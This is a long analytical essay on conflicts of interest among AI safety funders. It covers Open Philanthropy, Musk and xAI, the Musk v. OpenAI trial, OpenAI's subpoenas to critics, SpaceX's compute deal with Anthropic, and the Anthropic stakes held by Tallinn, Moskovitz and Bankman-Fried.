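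In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, but he returned within days. Tasha McCauley, a director since November 2018, resigned after his return, according to Piedmont Exedra. The board's legal power over the company had made a seat look valuable, but it was not enough to keep Altman out. The jury in Musk's case later sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict has little bearing on the grant, since the case was about OpenAI's obligations to Musk and its charitable mission, and OpenAI's lawyers argued, among other things, that he had sued too late.

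The evidence is consistent with Open Philanthropy's board seat having a modest influence on what OpenAI's leaders discussed and perhaps delaying the move to for-profit funding. It doesn't show that the seat changed OpenAI's course. The $30 million was a lot for a small field to spend on benefits that outsiders couldn't check.

Despite the grant, Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine reproduced. This counts against the idea that a funder will always protect a lab it once endorsed. But Moskovitz also became an early investor in Anthropic, which gave him a financial reason to prefer OpenAI's rival, so his later criticism of OpenAI does not clearly show that he was independent.

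## 2015 to 2026: Elon Musk as safety donor, OpenAI co-founder and xAI owner

When Elon Musk made his best-known safety gift, in 2015, he no longer owned his 3% stake in DeepMind. OpenAI, which he helped start later that year, was a nonprofit with no shares. Apart from Tesla's work on self-driving cars, he had little financial interest in how safety groups treated the leading AI labs. He gained one in 2023 when he founded xAI, because anything that slowed OpenAI could then help his own company.

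### What the $10 million paid for

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Soon afterwards, Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that he did so after seeing how many leading researchers, including DeepMind's founders, had signed the institute's open letter on AI safety.

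The institute set aside $6 million of the gift for a first round of grants, according to Open Philanthropy, which added money of its own. By July the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, so Open Philanthropy presumably contributed around $1 million. The institute kept Musk's other $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising.

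The winners included three projects on teaching AI systems what people want, a MIRI project on aligning superintelligent systems with human values, and a study of how to keep AI-driven weapons under human control. This work didn't involve judging companies, and Musk had no AI lab whose reputation it could harm.

The programme had a conflict of interest that came from people's roles, not from shares. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a £1 million grant to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), roughly a fifth of the round. Tallinn had co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and Musk was an adviser to CSER. CSER (2015) had disclosed Musk's role in the headline of its report on his gift. The Future of Life Institute's announcement introduced Tallinn as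 one of its founders but did not mention his role at CSER.

The two universities were obvious candidates in such a small field, and almost any expert judge would have known the applicants. Still, readers couldn't tell from the announcement that a founder of the grantmaker had also founded a grantee.

### Musk's pledge to OpenAI and the fight over control

Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against it, he testified that he had meant OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which in his view held "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" in AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

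OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in commitments, a figure Musk had pushed for. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, he argued that a much smaller sum would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he paid $38 million, which is 3.8% of the announced sum and a little over a quarter of the roughly $135 million the nonprofit raised.

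OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed Musk in court on how much he had contributed, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk had complained that Savitt's questions were "designed to trick me". In Musk's defence, his promise had no timetable and he left the board after just over two years, so OpenAI may not have needed the full amount from him in that time.

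Musk's promise to fill any funding gap gave him power over OpenAI, which couldn't easily plan without him. He used that power in September 2017, as the for-profit talks broke down. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that his terms would give him a path to sole control of artificial general intelligence. He replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying and keeping it a nonprofit.

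Musk testified that he could have founded OpenAI as a for-profit company and chose not to "for the public good". His position looks less settled in the emails. He had negotiated over a for-profit OpenAI that he would control, and Savitt also questioned him about pre-founding emails that discussed whether an ordinary for-profit might be better, as PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reported.

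In early 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which he ran. The other founders declined, and he left the board that February. OpenAI cited a potential future conflict of interest, because Tesla was doing more AI work. Karnofsky gave a similar reason when he left the board three years later. Musk's conflict was real, and leaving a board is a normal remedy, but OpenAI's explanation omitted the dispute over control.

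### March 2023: the pause letter and xAI

Musk incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, with himself as its sole director, according to state records cited by Verdict. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, which he signed, is dated 22 March. It asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
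|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 31 March | The institute publishes answers to criticism of the letter |
| April | News outlets report the Nevada filing |
| 16 June | Musk says he never expected a pause |

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live blog of the 2026 trial, says Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated the company. The day he signed is not public, but that order is right only if he signed almost two weeks before the letter's date. Musk had also done more than register the company. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* cited an Insider report that he had bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned.

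Critics suspected that Musk wanted OpenAI to pause so that he could catch up. The terms of the pause made this plausible, because they would have restrained only the few labs able to train a model stronger than GPT-4. A company with no model could have spent the six months hiring people and installing processors.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the idea "quite hilarious" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that "this is not about one company". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) say that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and that the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign.

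This is a good answer to the charge that Musk designed the letter, but he had other ties to the institute. His foundation was a major donor, according to Reuters, which first called it the primary donor and then corrected the story. He was also an adviser to the institute, according to an article reposted by AIPressRoom. A group can favour a donor's interests without letting the donor write anything. But the institute had warned about advanced AI long before xAI existed, and Bengio and Russell had their own reasons to want a pause.

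The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. If so, it was probably also too short for Musk to catch up with OpenAI. A pause that began in March 2023 would have ended before xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, that November, though it would still have narrowed OpenAI's lead.

Musk replied at a technology conference in France that June. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said, adding that he wanted his view on the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). If that is true, he can't have signed in the hope of gaining six months on OpenAI, but he also expected to give up nothing by signing, so his signature is weak evidence of whether he would have accepted a pause himself.

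A person can sincerely want everyone to stop building AI and still build it while others continue. Tegmark made that point about the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who he said "all know they can't pause alone" because competitors would overtake them. This might be true of Musk too, but the head of any AI company can give the same explanation, whether or not he means it.

Musk's weakest answer at the trial was about disclosure. Savitt asked why he hadn't revealed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter, and Musk called it "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed. He could have disclosed the plans in one sentence. Whether the letter was binding is irrelevant, because readers who saw his name took it as the opinion of a worried expert or businessman and would have read it differently had they known he was starting a competitor.

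Some of the attention that might have gone to whether a pause was wise went instead to Musk's motives and his fitness to ask for one, which also hurt the other signatories. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose research the letter cited, told Reuters it was "pretty rich" of him to sign, given the reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it.

### How xAI compares with what Musk asked of others

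Musk testified that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought to make a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). xAI also seeks to make a profit. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked to the lawyers that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the dangers he described.

Savitt also asked Musk about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" He may have been mocking the question, since he was arguing with Savitt and xAI itself uses the term "model card". xAI had been slow to publish the model card for Grok 4, which came out in August 2025, weeks after the model's release in July.

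Musk has long complained that OpenAI stopped sharing its work. Asked in court whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source, he said, "No, but it will." xAI has also sued to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what their training data includes. A district judge refused its request for an injunction, and the dispute went to an appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

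People have used Grok to make images of women without their consent, and *xAI Blasts Off* mentions reports of investigations and legal actions in several countries. In 2025, Grok answered questions on unrelated topics with false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans, and xAI blamed a rogue employee.

These incidents show that Musk hasn't held xAI to the standard he set for OpenAI. They don't prove that xAI is the worst of the AI companies, because other companies' models have failed badly too. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D in its 2025 company grades, which is some evidence that Musk's donations to the institute had not made it lenient toward xAI.

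### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a for-profit business with Microsoft's money. His main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had diverted his donations from the charitable purpose he intended. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. OpenAI denied promising to stay a nonprofit forever and argued that Musk's real aim was to slow it down and strengthen xAI.

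The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late and that the statute of limitations therefore barred both main claims. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

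Because the case was decided on the deadline, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, on the claim against Microsoft, or on OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, the argument that Musk's own misconduct should bar him from winning. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that this defence rested on his efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business. A ruling on it would have been the closest thing to a legal finding on his motives.

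xAI separately accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of xAI's former engineers to take them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk stood to gain if either suit hurt OpenAI, but his complaint about the charity could still be true. Several nonprofits with no company to promote also opposed OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI responded by asking whether they were independent of him.

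### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used the lawsuit to send subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents, to groups that had criticised its plans. One was the Midas Project, an AI company watchdog that had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its nonprofit days. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man brought the subpoena to the home of Tyler Johnston, the group's founder and only employee, on the evening of 19 August.

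Encode, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, had criticised the restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California bill that set transparency rules for large AI companies and protected whistleblowers. According to Encode's Nathan Calvin, whose account the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinnertime, and OpenAI demanded all his private communications about the bill. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all.

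The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* summarises the response from OpenAI's Jason Kwon. He said Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, so OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He added that having a sheriff serve subpoenas is standard, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only submitted comments on how to align it with other standards.

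Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the advocacy groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them" in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She also asked whether their backers held equity in competitors.

That is a fair question, since many of the largest AI safety donors have held such equity. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk in particular, because his motives mattered to its defence. But it could have found out whether Musk paid Encode by asking for a list of donors. It demanded Calvin's private messages about a state bill and the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, neither of which it needed for that purpose.

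Calvin said Musk wasn't involved with Encode, and Johnston denied taking Musk's money. OpenAI based its public argument on Encode's position in the lawsuit and suspicions about undisclosed donors, not on a payment. No record of Musk funding either group has become public. The Midas Project had criticised xAI in May 2025 for missing its own deadline for a safety policy, which would be unusual for a group secretly acting for Musk.

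An indirect financial link to Musk would be easier to find than a direct one, but much less significant. His 2015 gift went to 37 research teams, and his foundation later supported the Future of Life Institute, so much of the AI safety field could be linked to him through one or two grants. OpenAI would be among the most compromised organisations by that standard, because Musk gave it $38 million.

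The suspicion did harm even without proof. Johnston, working alone, had to deal with a legal demand from one of the world's richest startups. Calvin spoke to the San Francisco Standard about his subpoena, but waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to give a fuller account because he didn't want to distract from the bill.

Publishing a list of donors would help a group in this position, though it wouldn't have protected Encode from the subpoena. Some donors also give only anonymously. A group can easily show who paid it but can hardly prove that nobody else did, which gives accusers an advantage. Musk's public fight with OpenAI made the accusation believable, and critics who had never dealt with him had to respond to it.

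### SpaceX, xAI and Anthropic

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), and xAI's investors exchanged their shares for SpaceX shares. Musk was on both sides of the purchase. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, describes the two companies as under common control and warns investors that Musk will decide the outcome of shareholder votes. He held 85.1% of the voting power in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

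That month SpaceX also became a major supplier to Anthropic. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built with about 220,000 AI processors. Less than three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil", according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026) includes a post Musk wrote on the day of the announcement, saying that he had spent a lot of time the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure their model, Claude, was good for humanity, and "was impressed".

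Musk praised a competitor's safety work on the day it became his customer. He may have learned something from those meetings, but outsiders cannot tell how far the contract changed his mind. This time, at least, readers could see the business tie, because both companies had made it public.

The contract soon grew. SpaceX's May filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, put Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, the companies had amended the agreements by October, and Anthropic's filing gave a total of up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue and overtook the US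 government as its largest customer. That share comes to about $5 billion of the quarter's $14.6 billion in revenue.

These payments give Musk a financial interest in Anthropic even though he owns none of its shares. In 2023, a six-month pause would have cost xAI almost nothing. If a similar pause now led Anthropic to stop renting from SpaceX for six months, SpaceX would lose up to $18.6 billion in revenue at the full rate. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Anthropic would still need computing power to serve existing customers, and SpaceX could rent the processors to someone else or use them for Grok.

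Anthropic also has a reason to be careful with Musk, who owns a competing AI company. After fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Musk will be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power.

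## 2021: Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invest in Anthropic

In early 2021 Dario Amodei, who had just left OpenAI, was looking for investors in his new company, Anthropic. He approached Jaan Tallinn, among others, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested.

Tallinn's DeepMind shares were worth about $6 million when Google bought them, too little to matter much to someone as wealthy as he was. His Anthropic shares now make up most of a fortune of more than €10 billion. His stake in Anthropic is therefore a harder test of whether a donor can own part of an AI company and still fund work that might hurt it.

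### The $124 million round

Anthropic (2021) announced the $124 million round on 28 May. Tallinn led the round, and the other named investors were Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic planned to spend the money on research into large AI systems that people could steer and interpret. Amodei expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", which did not rule out selling products later.

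According to one second-hand account, Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. When the person who gave this account raised it with Anthropic employees, some replied that it had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities for its first couple of years. Moskovitz may have invested on that understanding, but Anthropic had made no public promise to that effect.

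Remmelt Ellen, who thinks safety donors should never have helped start Anthropic, says Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president. If Ellen is right, Moskovitz took advice from someone whose family stood to gain from the investment, though he presumably knew about the marriage.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research invested in its own name, and did so again in Anthropic's second round in 2022. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, it was later renamed Polaris Ventures. Polaris was probably then renamed Macroscopic, the Swiss nonprofit that gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025.

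If they are the same organisation, a safety grantmaker has itself been an Anthropic shareholder. At Open Philanthropy, the donors owned the shares, and staff could in principle choose grants without thinking about them. When a grantmaker owns shares directly, its budget rises and falls with their value, so its staff have their own reason to care about the price. Anthropic didn't say how much the centre invested in either round, and the centre may have sold its shares since.

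### Board seats, votes and the size of the stakes

Moskovitz became a board observer. Accounts of Tallinn's formal role differ, but the best evidence suggests he was never a director. Anthropic didn't mention a board seat for him when it announced the round. When Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, invested in 2023, Anthropic did announce that Spark's Yasmin Razavi had joined the board. Semafor, which interviewed Tallinn that year, also reported that he had not taken a seat. He could still have been an observer, since companies often don't announce such roles.

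Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy specialist whom Tallinn had recommended, got a seat on Anthropic's board. After he left, the seat stayed empty for some time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect part of the board, was responsible for filling it.

Tallinn's shareholder votes now count for very little. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains the voting rules in the final prospectus that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in November 2026. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the ordinary shares have the other 49.9%. That vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. Even if every ordinary shareholder voted with Tallinn, they could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

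The size of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's stakes is harder to establish. Anthropic did not say in 2021 how much of the $124 million each investor had contributed. Zinner, citing the prospectus, puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% but gives no figure for either donor. US rules require a prospectus to list anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so an investor below that threshold can own billions of dollars' worth without being listed. Moskovitz has since transferred his shares.

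### Tallinn's case for investing

In 2025 Ellen published a long essay arguing that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI development while claiming to make it safer. In the online discussion that followed, Tallinn described his policy, roughly, as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had followed similar ones.

He thought his critics were usually wrong to imply that AI would have arrived much later without his money, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. He also said that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly.

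Owning shares in an AI company is a form of insurance, because they should pay off most if AI advances fast, which is when Tallinn thinks safety groups will need the most money. Shares in a supermarket chain might make a donor just as rich, but not necessarily at the right time. The argument fails if the investment itself brings the danger much closer, so it depends heavily on whether Anthropic would have raised the money elsewhere.

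### Whether Anthropic needed safety donors

Tallinn said Anthropic's founders would certainly have raised as much without him, perhaps at a higher valuation. Other groups that left OpenAI to start companies had raised venture capital, and Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3, then the best-known language model. Ellen largely agreed, writing that the founders could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists.

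For its first two years, Anthropic relied heavily on people who were worried about AI. It named no venture capital firm among its investors in 2021 or 2022, and Sam Bankman-Fried, another safety donor, supplied $500 million of the $580 million second round through FTX. The venture capital firm Spark Capital invested in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI companies fashionable. Nobody can be sure whether ordinary investors would have funded Anthropic in early 2021.

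Tallinn also said that, as he understood it, the founders did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to heavily influence their early strategy. If so, they may have accepted a lower price to get investors like him. His money could then have mattered even if Anthropic would have raised the same sum elsewhere, because it gave the founders more freedom. Whether that freedom was good for safety depends on how they used it, and Anthropic went on to sell its models in competition with OpenAI's.

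He thought that having investors who shared the founders' concerns might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he was unsure. A venture capital firm could have invested as much, but it could not have reassured worried researchers in the same way. The strongest version of his claim, that the investment did not affect how fast AI developed, is therefore doubtful, but he is probably right that Anthropic would have existed in some form anyway.

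One participant in the discussion defended safety-minded investors and employees on other grounds. If everyone who worries about AI avoids the leading companies, the people who worry least will build it, which this participant considered worse than slightly faster development. This is a stronger reason to want careful people inside AI companies than to help create another company, which adds a competitor as well as a place for careful people to work.

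### How much of the wealth reaches safety groups

Tallinn's giving has grown, but far more slowly than his fortune. Ellen noted that grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Manifund put the 2025 total at $35 million. In SFF's main round in 2026, about $34 million came from donors other than Moskovitz, so Tallinn gave at most that much. Tallinn has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's page, but even doubling that maximum to about $68 million would be well under 1% of his estimated wealth in September 2026.

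Tallinn gave two reasons for the gap: the price of cryptocurrency and the difficulty of selling shares in private companies. His shares could make him a billionaire on paper without giving him any money to donate. In 2025 Ellen asked whether this explained why SFF's evaluators had been unable to make some of the grants they wanted. Tallinn said it was part of the reason, but he thought the question didn't quite fit SFF's method. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each group, and SFF combines the estimates, so there is no fixed cutoff for which groups deserve money.

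Any profitable investment would have given Tallinn more money to donate, so the link between wealth and giving is also not a specific reason to buy Anthropic's shares. Shares in a listed chipmaker such as Nvidia also tend to rise when AI companies spend more, and an investor can sell them on any trading day. Buying them from another investor gives the chipmaker no new money and little endorsement. Tallinn would almost certainly have made less from such shares than he did from Anthropic, but he could have started spending the profits years earlier.

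His defence also describes his conflict of interest. If he gives more when he is richer, and most of his wealth is in Anthropic, the groups he funds can expect more money when Anthropic does well.

### When the money arrives

Tallinn conceded that his policy "does not work too well" if dangerous AI comes very soon, because he might still be unable to sell. This is a serious problem for an argument about fast progress, since faster progress should raise the value of his shares but leave him less time to sell them and fund research.

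Investing first can do more good than giving immediately, even if each dollar achieves much less later. As an invented example, suppose a donor in 2021 can either give $10 million to safety groups or buy AI shares that will be worth $1 billion in 2027. If a dollar achieves only a tenth as much in 2027, because the field has more money and less time, the $1 billion would do as much good as $100 million given in 2021. That is ten times what the donor could have given then, so investing does more good in expectation if the chance of selling in time is above 10%.

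On these assumptions, the donor should invest even if a timely sale is unlikely. But what a dollar achieves could fall by much more than a factor of ten. If Anthropic succeeds, its founders and staff will become rich too, and many of them plan to give money away. Tallinn may therefore have the most to give when money from other donors is also most plentiful. Early money can also pay for things that later money can't, such as training researchers who need five years to become good.

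The calculation also leaves out any harm from the investment. Ellen asked whether the safety work Tallinn funded had made up for the extra AI development and competition the companies caused. Tallinn accepted that this was uncertain and said that people in SFF's funding rounds often discuss whether a project does more good than harm. His argument depends on his money adding almost nothing to the risk of a catastrophe, because a larger grant budget might not make up for even a slight increase.

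### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, had the chance to invest in Anthropic and turned it down. Mainly, he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and its views on safety, or to take part in something he thought made a catastrophe more likely. Another important reason was that investing might bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour.

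Disclosure can't resolve that last worry. A shareholder who tells readers about his shares helps them discount his opinions, but owning the shares may still change what he thinks. Dai avoided the problem in the only sure way, by never having a financial interest.

Tallinn brought up Dai's decision himself and said the criticism of his own policy was fair under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. A single safety donor who refused to invest in Anthropic might have changed nothing, because someone else would have bought the shares. But if Tallinn, Moskovitz and everyone who thought like them had refused, Anthropic would have lost most of the backers it named in 2021.

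Dai didn't accept this description of his reasons. He said he was too confused about such theories to apply them. He also suspected that one person's choices are very weak evidence of another's, since people differ in their ethics, their appetite for risk and their guesses about AI. He relies mostly on common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory.

Tallinn and Moskovitz could also have coordinated without an unusual decision theory, by talking to each other and agreeing not to invest. Ellen thinks that safety donors should have done this to stop another company from joining the race to build AGI. He acknowledges that it would have alienated Anthropic's founders, and that the donors would have given up both the profits and their influence on the company.

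Dai and Tallinn might both have chosen sensibly, because they contribute different things. Dai mostly contributes his judgement, which is worth less if readers suspect that shares have affected it, while Tallinn mostly contributes money. This defence of Tallinn is weaker in the case of SFF, because he publishes priorities for its grants, so his judgement affects which groups get the money.

### Endorsement and later criticism

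Ellen argued that people may reasonably take an investment in an AI company as an endorsement, and that the investor will then find it socially harder to criticise the company in public. Tallinn agreed. He had hesitated because investing might signal approval, and he discussed this in a call with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around the time of the round, but he invested anyway. In 2025, he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined, though he acknowledged that any difference might not be visible yet.

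Ellen proposed that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing in it. Engineers considering jobs there could then read them and decide for themselves, and outsiders could later check whether the executives had acted on them. Tallinn would have given up little by doing this in 2021. It would also have weakened the endorsement implied by his investment while letting him keep the shares, although Amodei might have preferred an investor who kept his concerns private.

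An Anthropic employee in the same discussion, who had joined in 2021 and strongly disagreed with Ellen about the company, described a similar safeguard. He had written down what would make him resign, including serious or wilful violations of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and had committed not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. A donor could likewise list what would lead him to sell his shares or speak out. The list would be more useful if he published it, because a private promise is easy to reinterpret once the shares are worth billions.

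Ellen also criticised what Tallinn asks SFF to support. SFF's published priorities included speed limits on AI, an off-switch and committees that could veto AI projects. Ellen thought most of them were too complicated to put real pressure on companies, which could go along with the process and weaken the rules later. He wanted Tallinn to pay for local campaigns against data centres instead. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed updating, and passed the criticism on to the people redrafting it.

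An Anthropic shareholder would lose a lot of money if a government built an off-switch and used it, but would lose nothing from a proposal that is never adopted. Ellen's complaint therefore weakens the case that SFF's priorities show Tallinn acting against his financial interest, but it doesn't show that his shares influenced those priorities. Tallinn is a programmer and may simply like technical solutions, and he was funding technical safety research long before Anthropic existed.

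### Tallinn's shares and views in 2026

Tallinn evidently still has a large holding. Anthropic makes up most of his wealth, according to one of the compilers of an Estonian rich list in Äripäev's radio programme *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal* (September 2026). That month Äripäev valued his assets at €10.3 billion, counting the Anthropic shares for the first time. By the morning of 19 November, before Anthropic's shares had started trading, the estimate had risen to €15.5 billion, according to Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026). These are journalists' estimates, but the increase alone was more than 100 times what SFF gave away in 2025.

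If the lion's share means at least half, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would now cost him upwards of €775 million.

The listing should gradually make Anthropic shares easier to sell. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and early investors often have to accept similar limits. According to Zinner, existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of the nearly $120 billion of stock sold in the offering. Once Tallinn can sell, he will no longer be able to cite illiquidity as a reason for giving slowly, and his policy of spending the proceeds on safety will be properly tested for the first time.

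His public statements have become harsher as the shares have risen. In 2023 he expressed doubts about Anthropic but praised its attention to safety. In December 2026, less than three weeks after the listing, he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people fail to keep AI under control, according to *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026). He said that AI is now helping to build more AI and that "that process needs to stop". He cited the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

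Tallinn feared an AI catastrophe long before he invested in Anthropic. In 2011 he already put the chance that one would cause human extinction in double figures, according to Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026). Owning part of Anthropic has evidently not stopped him from voicing these fears, and few shareholders would welcome a government's decision to block their own company's product. But this doesn't show that he speaks as freely about Anthropic's failings as he does about AI in general, because his call for a halt applied to the whole industry.

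The BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's own calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. Tallinn's proposal is open to that suspicion because he would let companies keep using their current models during a moratorium, so Anthropic could keep selling Claude while its competitors were unable to train anything better.

But Anthropic would also have to stop improving its own models, and investors who valued it at $1.5 trillion were paying for years of growth. The company has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure, and it might not need much of this capacity if it could no longer train new models. A shareholder who cared mainly about the value of his stake would be unlikely to ask for that.

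## 2021 to 2024: Sam Bankman-Fried's Anthropic stake and safety grants

In October 2021, five months after Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, Sam Bankman-Fried committed $500 million to the company, four times the total raised in their round. In February 2022, his FTX Foundation opened the Future Fund, which quickly became a large donor to AI safety. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's grantees lost their donor, and some had to give money back.

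### The $500 million investment

Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same technology circles, and both feared powerful AI. Grigera Naón (2026) writes in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that mutual acquaintances connected them soon after Amodei left OpenAI. Anthropic then had about 40 employees and had not yet released Claude.

Bankman-Fried invested through Alameda Research, a trading firm he controlled alongside FTX. In Anthropic's second funding round in 2022, the investment became about 44.5 million shares, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) puts the stake at 13.56% of the company, implying a valuation of about $3.7 billion. Bankman-Fried supplied 71% of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first two rounds.

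Tallinn has said that these shares carried no votes. Bankman-Fried therefore had less formal power over Anthropic than Tallinn, who had invested much less, and could not justify the purchase as a way to vote for safer policies. But his financial interest was the same as it would have been with voting shares. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Alameda $50 million.

### Where the money came from

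A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in June 2026. Parker (2026) wrote in the court's opinion, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, that the defendant had assured customers their deposits were safe while "spending customer funds on real estate, political contributions, and investments".

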